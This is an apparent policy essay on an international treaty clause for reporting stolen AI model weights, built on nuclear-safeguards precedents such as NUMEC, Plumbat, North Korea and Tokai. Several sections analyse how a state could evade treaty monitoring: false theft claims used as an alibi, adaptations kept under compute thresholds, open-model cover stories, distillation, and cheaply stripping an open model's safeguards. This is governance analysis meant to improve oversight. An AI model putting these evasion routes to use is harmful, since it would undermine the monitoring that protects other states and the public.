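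Nuclear agreements set a quantity below which a loss does not require a special report, and the obvious equivalent for weights is a share of the model file. At a closed site limited to one gigabyte a day, a thief would need 100 days to take a tenth of a one-terabyte model, so a report triggered at that point would come while most of the file was still inside. But the large public service in the earlier example sent out four unexplained gigabytes on an ordinary day. At that rate it would reach a tenth of the file every 25 days, and the company would report a possible theft about 15 times a year without having lost anything. The clause therefore uses the volume of data as a trigger only at closed sites, and uses reads, copies and broken controls everywhere else.

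The clause on reporting broken controls comes from the nuclear rule on damaged containment. The clause requires a report only after an actual intrusion or failure, because software always has some flaws, and a company that had to report every one that might expose its weights would be reporting constantly.

### How sure, and how soon

Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, but under New York's law it can start when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The New York test suits a treaty better because a company can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw an obvious conclusion.

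A low standard of proof brings false alarms. Suppose ten companies each find two unexplained reads of their weights a month, or 240 a year in total. An agency that received a report of every one would soon stop paying attention. If the companies reported only the reads they couldn't explain within 72 hours, and could explain nine in ten, the agency would get 24 reports a year, which a small staff could follow up.

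The clause also has to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. At OpenAI, one team had seen signs of trouble weeks before the company's leaders understood what was happening. If only the leaders' knowledge counted, a company could delay its reports by keeping its leaders badly informed. The period should start when any team responsible for the model or its security has the relevant facts. Companies would then need a quick way to pass alarms to senior staff, much as an American nuclear plant covered by safeguards must telephone its regulator immediately.

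The 72-hour limit matches the limits in New York and Illinois, and the one in the EU's data protection law for breaches of personal data. The EU law also lets a company supply details in stages, which is why the first notice is separate from the full report. California and New York let developers amend a report when they learn more. A treaty should also allow this, since a report written on the third day will contain mistakes.

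A full report also needs a deadline, because a missed deadline is at least easy to prove. Iran's promise to report on its uranium had no fixed deadline, which made the report easier to put off. Thirty days is long enough for investigators to search the logs.

### What to tell, and whom

The two state laws require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The clause's first notice is almost as short, but it adds the state of the encryption because that determines how worried everyone else should be. If thieves have an encrypted file and the key never left a protected chip, the company can make the file useless by destroying the key.

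The full report is much more demanding, mainly because of the logs. Companies routinely delete old logs to save space, so the government has to order them on the first day to stop deleting. If other states later doubt that there was a theft, they will want records made before anyone had considered what account to give.

The CPPNM lets the state that lost nuclear material decide whom to warn. The clause takes this decision away from the state because a stolen file can reach any country within minutes, so every party is affected. It also goes further than the California and New York laws, which allow officials to pass a report to other authorities but don't require it.

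Reports to California and New York are exempt from public-records laws. Instead, both states will publish anonymised figures once a year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. American securities rules, by contrast, require public disclosure of the incident. A treaty needs something between secrecy and publication, because a warning to a hundred governments would probably leak, as the IAEA's confidential report on Iran did. The agency should write each warning assuming the thief will read it, and share the full report with only a few named inspectors.

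### Copies in military hands

States would probably resist the military provision more than any other. The CPPNM does not apply to material in military use. A government could reasonably object that reporting a theft from a weapons laboratory would reveal to its enemies that the laboratory has the model and that someone has broken in.

But copying the nuclear exclusion would leave a large gap in reporting. A stolen copy is equally useful to the thief whether it came from a company's server or an air force's. A state could also end its duty to report on a copy by moving it into military custody. As a compromise, the clause requires the state to report that a copy of a named model is gone but lets it withhold where the copy was and what it was for. The model nuclear agreement is a partial precedent, since it requires a state to tell the IAEA when it withdraws material for a permitted military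 use.

If states refused even that, the agreement could require them to record each transfer of declared weights to military custody, but not to report later losses. The agency would know that the military copy existed but would not learn if it was stolen. Other governments would have to accept that some stolen models would spread without warning.

### Would anyone comply?

Reporting a theft can help a government. The agency can ask other companies whether the same intruders have been in their systems, hosting platforms can remove copies, and police abroad may seize a drive before the thief duplicates it. But the report also exposes a weakness and brings inspectors into a laboratory that the government may prefer to keep closed. A thief who learns that the theft has been noticed may also cover their tracks or sell the file quickly, so the clause allows the warning to be delayed, much as the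 Attorney General can delay disclosure under American securities rules. The agency still receives the report immediately.

A simplified calculation shows how the parts of the clause fit together. Let E be the cost of exposure, H the value of the help, p the chance that others discover a loss the state has hidden, and S the penalty if they do. A state that weighs only these things will report if

E − H < p × S

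Suppose a state that reports a theft suffers 10 units of harm from exposure and gets help worth 2, while a state that hides one has a 10% chance of being discovered. The penalty for hiding a theft then has to exceed 80 units to make reporting the better choice. If whistleblowers and better monitoring raise the chance of discovery to 40%, a penalty above 20 is enough. If protection for prompt reporters also reduces the harm from exposure to 4, the penalty only has to exceed 5. A treaty that relied on punishment alone would need penalties that states are unlikely to accept, or to apply to each other.

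This protection has a precedent in American aviation, where pilots who report their own violations within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was neither deliberate nor criminal. In return, the authorities learn about dangers they would otherwise have missed. The clause offers the same exchange to a state that reports a theft its poor security allowed. Other states could still draw conclusions from the reports, and a government that reported four thefts in two years would have trouble persuading anyone to share a model with it.

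Penalties for failing to report a loss would need to be larger than those in New York's law. That law's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, so a fine of 1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company could easily decide that the publicity would cost more. Belfield's plan suggests a stronger penalty for governments, which could lose access to advanced chips if they hid a loss. That would hurt most states, though not one that makes its own chips.

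The penalty should also grow with the delay. If a state faced the full penalty one hour after the deadline, it would have no reason to report after that. New York charges companies $1,000 for each day they fail to file a required ownership statement, and a treaty could set a much larger daily fine for late notices.

There is good reason to doubt that a reporting duty would stop a model from spreading, especially after a public leak, when the loss is already common knowledge. A report comes after the weights have been copied and cannot retrieve them. Notifying an international agency would not have helped Meta get LLaMA's weights back.

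Stolen weights can't be recalled, but that is a weaker argument against requiring notice when the theft is secret. States accepted a similar duty in 1986, after Chernobyl, when they agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross borders. Fallout can't be recalled either, but people who are warned can stay indoors, and farmers can keep their cows off the grass. After a warning about stolen weights, other governments can repair the software flaws that the model is good at finding, and cloud companies can watch for customers trying to run it. If a limit on outgoing data forces the thief to copy the file slowly, an early warning may stop the theft before it is complete.

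A prompt notice also puts the state's account on record before anyone knows where the copy will turn up. If a foreign army is found using the model a year later, investigators can compare their findings with that account. They could not do so if the state first reported a theft after the discovery.

A dishonest state could also benefit from the protection for prompt reporters. A government that had given a copy of the weights to its own weapons laboratory could report a theft within 72 hours, hand over carefully prepared logs and ask for the same leniency as a real victim. The protection should therefore cover only the failure to guard the weights, and end if the state turns out to have had the copy all along.

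## Have reported nuclear losses ever concealed a state's diversion?

No state is known to have reported a theft of nuclear material to hide its own diversion. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a false report that worked would still be recorded as a real theft.

Four well-documented cases come close to a reported loss concealing a state's diversion. Israel may have obtained uranium that disappeared from an American factory, and very probably obtained uranium that disappeared from a ship in 1968. North Korea gave inspectors a false history of its plutonium. Japan announced a large shortfall of plutonium, most of which turned out to come from waste, radioactive decay and poor estimates.

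| Case | What was missing | Explanation given | Did the owner or the state claim a theft? | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUMEC, United States, 1965 | 93.8 kg of uranium-235, and more later | Losses in processing | No | Nothing |
| Plumbat, 1968 | 200 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate | None that held up | No | A paper trail and a confession, in part |
| North Korea, 1992 | Nothing from the books | One small plutonium separation | No | Physical signatures, until North Korea refused access |
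| Tokai, Japan, 2003 | 206 kg of plutonium | Waste, decay and overestimates | No | Access and better estimates, for most of it |

### Uranium missing from a factory in Pennsylvania

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) made reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium in the town of Apollo. The US government owned the uranium, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the nuclear regulator, supplied it under leases and contracts. In the spring of 1965, NUMEC was about to close a large contract and could not account for all of the uranium.

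Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office, to review the case, and GAO (1967) reported the AEC's findings. Between 1957 and October 1965, the plant had lost 178 kg of uranium-235. The AEC attributed 84.2 kg to known causes, such as discharges into sewers and chimneys, but could not explain the other 93.8 kg. The unexplained loss was almost four significant quantities, though only about 0.6% of what the plant had received.

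The US Department of Energy's history *Highly Enriched Uranium* lists 269 kg of uranium unaccounted for at the plant before 1968, rising to 345 kg over the plant's whole life. In *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), two former officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), put the total at more than 330 kg by 1968, which looks like the lifetime total with the wrong date.

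NUMEC blamed its losses on the manufacturing work. The largest came from making fuel for an experimental nuclear rocket engine, which the company called "an extremely dirty and dusty process". It argued that a lot of uranium was stuck in about 700 used air filters, and that workers had buried more in waste they believed contained almost none. The AEC could test part of this explanation. In the autumn of 1965, workers dug up two burial pits while AEC staff watched, and NUMEC eventually recovered about 7.4 kg.

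GAO tried to follow the rocket uranium through the plant, but the paperwork was little help because foremen had lost or thrown away some of the transfer slips before anyone entered them in the ledger. When the AEC asked for production records, it learned that supervisors had destroyed many of them, supposedly by mistake, in a "clean up" during a strike in early 1964.

NUMEC had also returned more uranium on the rocket contract than it had received, but with 67 kg less uranium-235 in it. Someone must have mixed in less enriched uranium from other jobs. This could have happened through careless scrap recovery, or because a thief was replacing the weight of what he took. GAO found no evidence of diversion, but it could not determine when or where in the plant the uranium had gone missing.

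The AEC had assumed that a company would look after uranium it had to pay for. NUMEC paid about $929,000, including charges and interest, for the 67 kg shortage on the rocket contract. This protected the government's money, but a foreign government that wanted a bomb would have considered that a low price for more than two and a half significant quantities of uranium.

In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that the agency's accounting system relied on honesty and might miss a deliberate, systematic diversion. They advised the AEC to tell Congress that it had no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out. The minutes of this briefing are among the 42 documents on the case, many of them newly declassified, that Mattson summarises in *The NUMEC Affair*.

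Other plants also had large amounts of uranium unaccounted for. The Department of Energy lists 325 kg at a commercial competitor, Nuclear Fuels Services, and 1,017 kg at the government's Y-12 plant, while the department's Savannah River site apparently gained 422 kg. Gilinsky and Mattson reply that NUMEC's unexplained losses were a much larger share of the uranium it handled. The AEC had thought NUMEC's share was higher than at comparable plants, but not surprisingly high.

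By 1982, the owners of the Apollo plant had recovered 95 kg of uranium-235 while cleaning it out, and they estimated that another 31 kg was in the walls and floors. The NRC still expected 337 kg to remain missing.

### Did it go to Israel?

NUMEC's founder, the chemist Zalman Shapiro, had close business and personal ties to Israel, and his company regularly shipped nuclear goods there. In September 1968 four Israelis connected with intelligence visited the plant, including Rafi Eitan, who had organised the capture of Adolf Eichmann. According to NUMEC, they discussed plutonium-powered generators. The visit shows that Israeli intelligence was interested in the company, but it cannot explain a loss that the AEC had found three years earlier.

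In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that one night in 1965 he had seen workers load a truck with canisters of the type used for highly enriched uranium, and that the shipping papers were for Israel. He had waited 15 years to say so, and he was in a dispute with the plant's later owner. Shapiro denied any diversion, and prosecutors never charged him.

The best evidence is a sample that the CIA reportedly collected in 1968 near Dimona, the site of Israel's secret reactor. According to Mattson, it contained uranium enriched to 97.7%. Only one plant, in Portsmouth, Ohio, produced uranium at that level. All of it went into fuel for the US Navy, and NUMEC processed some of that fuel.

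Sceptics thought the sample could have come from enriched uranium that the United States had openly sold to Israel. Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the AEC, recorded this possibility in his note of a 1978 meeting with two government inspectors about the sample. The Department of Energy's history lists 19 kg of such exports. Mattson answers that the only authorised fuel was for a research reactor 100 km from Dimona and was enriched to 93%.

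If the figure of 97.7% is right, sloppy work at Apollo can't explain how American naval uranium got to Israel. But the sample would identify only the enrichment plant, Portsmouth, whose uranium other companies also made into naval fuel. Traces in the environment also wouldn't show whether Israel had a few grams or a hundred kilograms. The CIA has never released the laboratory's results, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

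Secrecy is a large part of why decades of inquiry settled nothing. The other part is delay:

- In 1966 the AEC saw no need for an FBI inquiry into the loss. FBI agents did interview Shapiro that June, about whether he should register as a foreign agent, but didn't ask about the missing uranium.
- The FBI looked into Shapiro's Israeli contacts in 1968 and 1969, at the CIA's request. Its first investigation of the disappearance itself began only in 1976, when Attorney General Edward Levi ordered one.
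- The CIA did not give the FBI all it knew. It wanted to protect its sources, and its officials told Congress that they had nothing that would stand up in court.
- GAO tried again in 1978. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010) quotes its complaint that the CIA and FBI had continually refused it documents. GAO had no power to compel them, as GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979) explains, and it could not say whether a diversion had occurred.

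The people who saw more of the evidence didn't agree either. In 1976 a senior CIA official, Carl Duckett, told the NRC that the missing uranium was in Israel. A White House aide who heard the CIA's case in 1977 called it "persuasive, though not conclusive". Charles Keller, who had led the AEC's outside checks on NUMEC's accounts, thought the plant had probably lost most of the material through careless work. He added that a plant run so badly was the kind he would choose if he wanted to steal uranium.

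In 2009 a senator asked the NRC to clear Shapiro, NUMEC's president, of illegally diverting uranium. The NRC replied that it could not "unequivocally conclude" that nobody had diverted material, according to *Senator Pressures NRC to Clear NUMEC President of Illegal Uranium Diversions* by IRmep, a group critical of pro-Israel lobbying.

Apollo is a poor precedent for a staged theft. The company and the regulator both argued that nothing had been stolen. If uranium was stolen, they mistook the loss for waste or passed it off as waste, and the thief was working for a foreign government rather than the one that owned the uranium.

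### The cargo of the Scheersberg A

On 17 November 1968 the freighter *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp for Genoa with 560 drums of yellowcake, a crude uranium concentrate. It never reached Genoa. Time's *Uranium* reports that the ship docked at the Turkish port of Iskenderun on 2 December without its cargo of about 200 tonnes, worth $3.7 million.

American officials took the news calmly, since yellowcake needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. But the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes it as critically important for fuelling Israel's Dimona reactor, which made plutonium for weapons. Two hundred tonnes of concentrate contain up to 170 tonnes of uranium, which is 17 times the IAEA's significant quantity of 10 tonnes for natural uranium.

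Nobody reported the loss. Euratom, the European Community's nuclear agency, discovered it about two months after the ship sailed, when it made a routine check with the Italian paint company that was supposed to receive the uranium and was told it had not arrived. The IAEA relies on the same comparison of shipper's and receiver's records. The comparison detected the loss, but it could only show that the uranium had not arrived.

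Tracing the missing material required detectives, and Euratom had no police powers, so after a few months it asked Western security services for help. According to Time, West Germany began an investigation in 1969 and then abruptly stopped it, for reasons that remained unclear.

The buyer on paper was Asmara, a small West German chemical firm. Davenport, Eddy and Gillman's *The secrets of Israel's Bomb coup*, a newspaper extract from their book on the affair, describes Asmara's links with the Israeli military, including the sale of 300 decontamination kits to the army. The choice of an Italian processor also reduced scrutiny, because a shipment between two Community countries attracted less attention than an export.

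The ship's ownership gave investigators their best lead. In 1973 Norwegian police arrested an Israeli agent, Dan Arbel, after a team from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, killed the wrong man in Lillehammer. Under questioning he named the *Scheersberg A* as a ship he had owned on paper for an Israeli operation. Mattson writes that Rafi Eitan organised the uranium's diversion soon after visiting Apollo. In the usual account, the crew transferred the drums to an Israeli ship at sea.

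Israel denied responsibility. No inspector could look for the uranium in Israel, because Dimona was not under international safeguards. But the papers and Arbel's statement fit together well, and no comparable evidence points to another culprit.

The public first learned of the affair in 1977, when Paul Leventhal, a former Senate lawyer, described it at a conference. The European Commission had kept quiet for more than eight years, apparently out of embarrassment. Several governments had known since 1969, at least through their security services, but none publicly warned other countries. The CPPNM's duty to warn other states did not yet exist.

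The affair Euratom called Plumbat is the clearest example here of a state obtaining nuclear material by deception. Israel's agents used a false sale, so the uranium looked like ordinary freight until the ship was empty. Reporting a theft would have brought in the police while the drums were still at sea.

### North Korea's plutonium

In North Korea's case, the question was whether its records were complete, since they showed no missing material. In May 1992 the country gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, which included about 90 grams of plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor.

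Inspectors tested this by wiping surfaces inside the plant and analysing the specks of plutonium they picked up. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which resets the clock. If r is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, and t is the time in years since the separation, then approximately

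r = e^(0.0485 × t) − 1

| Time since separation | Americium-241 per atom of plutonium-241 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% |
| 2 years | 10% |
| 3 years | 16% |

If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, the plutonium particles should all have been the same age. The inspectors found particles of several ages and concluded that it had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste samples also differed in isotopic make-up from the plutonium North Korea had declared as the product, although both should have come from the same fuel. This meant there had to be more plutonium and more waste than North Korea had declared.

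The analysis could not show how much plutonium North Korea had separated. Outside estimates ran from a few grams to more than 10 kg, depending on how many fuel rods the operators had replaced while the reactor was shut down in 1989. American satellite images showed two sites near Yongbyon that looked like hidden waste stores, and samples from them could have narrowed the range. North Korea insisted they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme.

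In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board of Governors found the country non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to cooperate. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors out of the two sites.

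A second chance to reconstruct the reactor's history was lost in 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods without letting inspectors select and set aside the ones they needed. Measuring those rods would have shown how long they had been in the core, and so whether the operators had replaced an earlier load. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme, and the deal put off resolving the missing history for years. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. How much plutonium it had before 1992 is still unknown.

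The inspectors got further than the investigators of NUMEC because they had collected the samples themselves, with North Korea's permission, in a plant it had declared. They could therefore show the results to the Board without exposing a spy. The findings proved the declaration false, but only further access could have shown where the rest of the plutonium was. North Korea refused that access, which gave the Board a reason to act but kept the amount of plutonium secret.

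### The shortfall at Tokai

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, was 206 kg of plutonium short, enough for 25 bombs by the IAEA's measure. The shortfall had built up since the plant opened in 1977 and came to about 3% of roughly 6,900 kg.

The operator said that most of the plutonium had never left the plant's own processes. About 90 kg had probably gone into liquid waste. Another 30 kg had decayed, mainly by the same change from plutonium-241 to americium that had exposed North Korea. That left 86 kg, and the operator suspected that much of it had never existed. The expected amount came from reactor operators, who calculate how much plutonium a fuel rod contains from how long and at what power it was used. If their calculations were 1% too high, the plant would appear to have lost 69 kg that was never there.

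A revision that April, which attributed more of the plutonium to waste, reduced the unexplained amount to about 59 kg. Whether this is a lot depends on how the errors behave. At the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA expects of reprocessing plants, errors that all ran in the same direction year after year would give the total a standard deviation of 69 kg, and a gap of 59 kg would be unremarkable. If each year's errors were independent and the plant handled equal amounts in each of 25 years, the standard deviation would be

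0.01 × (6,900 ÷ 25) × √25 ≈ 14 kg

and 59 kg would be more than four standard deviations, far too much for chance. The first assumption is closer to the truth, since the same kinds of calculation and instrument were in use throughout.

Japan had other evidence in its favour. IAEA inspectors had worked at Tokai since it opened, with their own cameras, seals and samples, and found no sign that anyone had removed plutonium. In 2004 the agency concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Critics accept that a diversion is unlikely, but they object that it took a quarter of a century to explain a gap this size in one of the most closely inspected countries.

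The operator had answered a similar question more convincingly at a neighbouring plant at Tokai, which made plutonium fuel. In 1994 the public learned that about 70 kg of plutonium was stuck in that plant's equipment, where nobody could measure it accurately. The operator took equipment apart, cleaned it and recovered the plutonium, and by late 1996 it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg. At the reprocessing plant, it cannot recover plutonium that existed only in a reactor calculation, so some of the last 59 kg will probably never be explained.

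## When would a false claim of theft help a state hide a military adaptation?

Japan had to explain the shortfall at Tokai because the plant held less plutonium than it had recorded. A state that secretly gives its army a copy of a declared model has no shortfall to explain, because the original file stays where it was. It has a reason to claim a theft only if somebody discovers the copy.

The scenario, which is hypothetical, runs as follows:

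1. A state registers a company's model, which took 10²⁶ operations to train, under a treaty that forbids undeclared military adaptation.
2. The defence ministry secretly orders the company to hand over a copy. The copy register does not change.
3. A military laboratory trains the copy further on its own data, using less computation than the treaty's threshold.
4. A year later, a foreign intelligence service finds the adapted model and recognises it as a version of the declared one.
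5. Other states accuse the government of breaking the treaty. It answers that thieves stole the weights and adapted the model themselves.

### How much computation an adaptation takes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set the same training limits as the tentative draft treaty discussed earlier. An adaptation that used all of the 10²² operations allowed without a report would take

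10²² ÷ 10²⁶ = 0.01%

of the computation that went into the original model. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the draft leaves unmonitored, cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would complete 10²² operations in about 18 days.

Published military adaptations have stayed below that limit. The best-known is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported. Six Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the army's leading research body, adapted a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, the researchers trained the model on only 100,000 military dialogue records.

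Two newer projects give enough detail for a better estimate. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a project of two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, adapted an 8-billion-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, using American military doctrine and news that anyone can download. Training took about 166 chip-hours on two or three chips at a time. The adapted model scored 86% on the project's multiple-choice test of military knowledge, compared with 77% for Alibaba's own finished version.

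*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American company EdgeRunner AI adapted a free OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights. The company compared its model with GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, on four military tests at three settings each. The adapted model did better in three of the twelve comparisons and worse in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference. Some of those seven results are weak evidence that the models perform equally well, because the tests were small. On the cyber test, which had 142 questions, the adapted model's error rate at the medium setting was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

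| Adapted model | Weights | Military training data | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | 13 billion | 100,000 dialogue records | About 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Salute-LLM | 8 billion | 107 million tokens of doctrine and 255,000 questions with answers | Up to 6 × 10²⁰ |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 20 billion | 1.6 million records | Less than 8 × 10²¹ |

These are rough estimates. The first assumes records of 1,000 tokens and three passes through the data. The second assumes each chip completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is probably too high. The third assumes every record had the maximum length of 4,096 tokens and the model used all its weights on each token, so the true figure is probably much lower.

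A frontier model is harder to adapt within the limit. If it uses 500 billion weights on each token, 10²² operations allow about 3.3 billion tokens of training, or some 30 passes through the doctrine that Park and colleagues collected. But they used most of their training time on general material that kept the model from losing its other skills. Repeating all of their training on the larger model could take almost 4 × 10²² operations, so the laboratory would have to leave some of it out.

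Trial runs may also count toward the limit. FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 fine-tuning runs, many of them to find the best settings. Scher and colleagues include large searches of this kind in their definition of a training run, so an army that experimented as much could exceed the limit even if no single run was large.

Military demand goes well beyond these projects. The US Army's analysts built three generations of their own model on local hardware, according to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024). McFaul and Bresnick found in procurement records that a Chinese military laboratory asked in May 2025 for sixteen H100s to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models (*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. IANS's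 *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes an October 2024 notice for models that the Chinese army could adapt on its own office network. Such notices record what the army wanted to buy, but don't show that it got a working system.

It also takes much more work to build a model that can help choose targets than one that answers questions about doctrine. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that Chinese military experts found one DeepSeek model too large for small drones, and that a more compact one sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Fixing such faults takes trials, equipment and people. A secret adaptation could therefore stay well below the compute threshold and still involve enough people that one of them might reveal it.

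### Why a theft claim works mainly as an alibi

A government that reported a theft as soon as its army had taken a copy would be telling inspectors about a loss they had no reason to suspect. The claim becomes useful when the adapted model turns up somewhere it shouldn't be. How useful depends on where that is:

| Where the adapted model turns up | How well a theft explains it |
|---|---|
| On rented servers used for a cyberattack by an unknown attacker | Well, because thieves could have rented them |
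| With a foreign army or a militia | Well, because thieves could have sold it |
| On the state's own military network | Badly, because the army still has to explain how it got a stolen copy |
| Nowhere, but the army's systems have suddenly improved | Not at all, and a claim would draw attention to the declared model |

Whether the government's answer is credible depends on where the foreign service found the model, which the scenario leaves out. A theft would explain how a copy left the company, but not why the copy is on an army's computers, unless the army says that it bought or recovered the stolen file. Theft also wouldn't easily explain why the model had been trained on that army's manuals and radar data, because foreign thieves would have little reason to do this even if they could get the material.

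The government could claim theft before or after the military adaptation is discovered. Waiting lets it avoid making a claim it may never need, but a late claim looks like an excuse and would break a rule like the 72-hour deadline in the model clause. An early claim would predate any discovery and may earn the leniency that the clause offers for prompt reporting, but it would also bring in inspectors when the adaptation might never have been discovered.

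Good monitoring makes secret copying harder, but it also gives a state that copies anyway a much stronger reason to falsely claim theft. If the agency's own equipment monitored the storage system, the ministry's copy would appear as an unexplained read of the complete weights. The state would then have to explain the discrepancy by a deadline, much as it would if a drum of nuclear material were missing.

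### Four kinds of false or misleading claim

In the simplest version, the government invents the theft and fabricates evidence of an intrusion. It has to persuade the company's security staff to vouch for that evidence or keep the staff away from it. Anyone who knows the evidence is false could later tell the agency, and a treaty might offer them protection and asylum for doing so.

A government could also let an ally steal the weights, for example by telling the company to postpone a security upgrade. The intrusion would be real, and the logs would show weights going to a foreign address. The ally would then adapt the model and share the result. However, the first government would lose control of the copy, and the ally could threaten to reveal the secret. Both governments would also have to stay silent for years, though several governments did so after the Plumbat affair.

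A break-in by the state's own intelligence service produces better evidence, because the company's engineers find a real intrusion and report it in good faith. The officials who pass the report to the agency may not know who was responsible either. If the service leaves no sign of where it came from, nobody has to forge anything, and the only people who deceive the agency are those who know who did it and say nothing.

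Engineers in that position would probably suspect foreigners first, since governments have been warning them about foreign attempts to copy models. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reports that three American agencies described "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. Distillation doesn't take the weights, but a company that has heard such warnings will readily believe that a foreign thief did. The intelligence service would still prefer to go unnoticed, and it gets this alibi only because it failed to hide its break-in from the company.

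Finally, a state may suffer a real theft and later use it as an excuse. Suppose foreign criminals steal the weights in March and the state reports the theft. In June, its army secretly takes another copy to adapt. If someone finds the adapted model the following year, the government can point to the March report, which was true when it was made.

This excuse has no equivalent in nuclear accounting. If investigators prove that thieves took a particular drum of plutonium, they have also shown that the state did not divert it. Proof that thieves took a set of weights does not show whether the army has the same weights, because both can hold a copy. A state whose weights were stolen could help inspectors investigate the theft, show them genuine evidence and still be hiding a military adaptation.

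### What the claim costs

Falsely reporting a theft invites an investigation. Under the model clause, inspectors would receive the preserved logs and a list of everyone with access to the weights. If the company had in fact given the weights to the ministry, some of those people would know. The state also admits to poor security, and the company may lose customers and investors.

A rough calculation shows how much the timing matters. Let D be the chance that others find the adapted model and L the penalty the state would face without an alibi. Let a be the share of that expected penalty that the claim removes, C the cost of the claim itself and R the expected penalty for lying. The claim pays if

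D × a × L > C + R

In a hypothetical example, the penalty L is 100 units and the state loses 10 by making the claim. Inspectors have a 20% chance of exposing the lie, in which case the state would lose a further 50, so R is 0.2 × 50 = 10.

| Situation | Gain (D × a × L) | Cost (C + R) |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, with a 10% chance of discovery | 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| After discovery, when fewer people believe it | 1 × 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
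| After an unexplained read that already brings inspectors | 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 | 0 + 10 = 10 |

With these numbers, a state gains from filing a false report in advance only if inspectors are already coming. Once others have found the model, claiming theft helps the state only slightly, and it would not help if inspectors had a 30% chance of exposing the lie instead of 20%. When a real theft is already on record, the state has already incurred C and most of the evidence is genuine, so it risks little by using that theft as an excuse.

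### Better explanations than theft

Saying nothing is usually an easier way for a state to hide a military adaptation than falsely claiming theft. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements on AI and finds that hidden computing sites become much harder to detect as the computation needed for a violation falls. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the same power per chip, sixteen H100s would draw about 16 kilowatts, less than many office buildings use.

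Tracing chips to their owners wouldn't close the gap, because an army needs only sixteen chips. Researchers had linked 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest had smaller known owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands or even millions had no known owner.

If silence fails, the state can say that its army started from a model that anyone can download. This would often be true, and the state would then need no cover story. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges that China's military has very likely used a mix of proprietary and open models for intelligence work. A military adaptation is also easy to hide among open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 published models derived from Qwen alone, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) points out that users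 can adapt and rename such a model, which makes its origin hard to trace.

The best open models are also close enough to the frontier to be useful for some military work. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September 2026 finding that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the open model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars. An army that wants a model for hacking may therefore see little reason to risk taking a declared one. However, a provenance test would expose the lie about an open model if it linked the adapted model to the declared weights.

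A state could also claim that it had developed the model independently. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot made a similar claim in July 2026, when it credited its own innovations and denied American allegations that it had distilled its Kimi K3 model from others. Under a treaty with a compute threshold, though, this claim can do a state more harm than the accusation. If the adapted model is as capable as one that took 10²⁶ operations to train, a government that says it built the model from scratch may be admitting to a very large undeclared training run. The claim is better suited to small models, which an army could plausibly have trained itself.

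An army can also avoid using the declared file through distillation. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne, found that researchers with military links had trained domestic models on the answers of American ones. One military intelligence unit couldn't use GPT-3.5 on its classified systems, so it had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. That model could run entirely on military networks. An army that can get what it needs this way doesn't have to explain any missing or copied weights.

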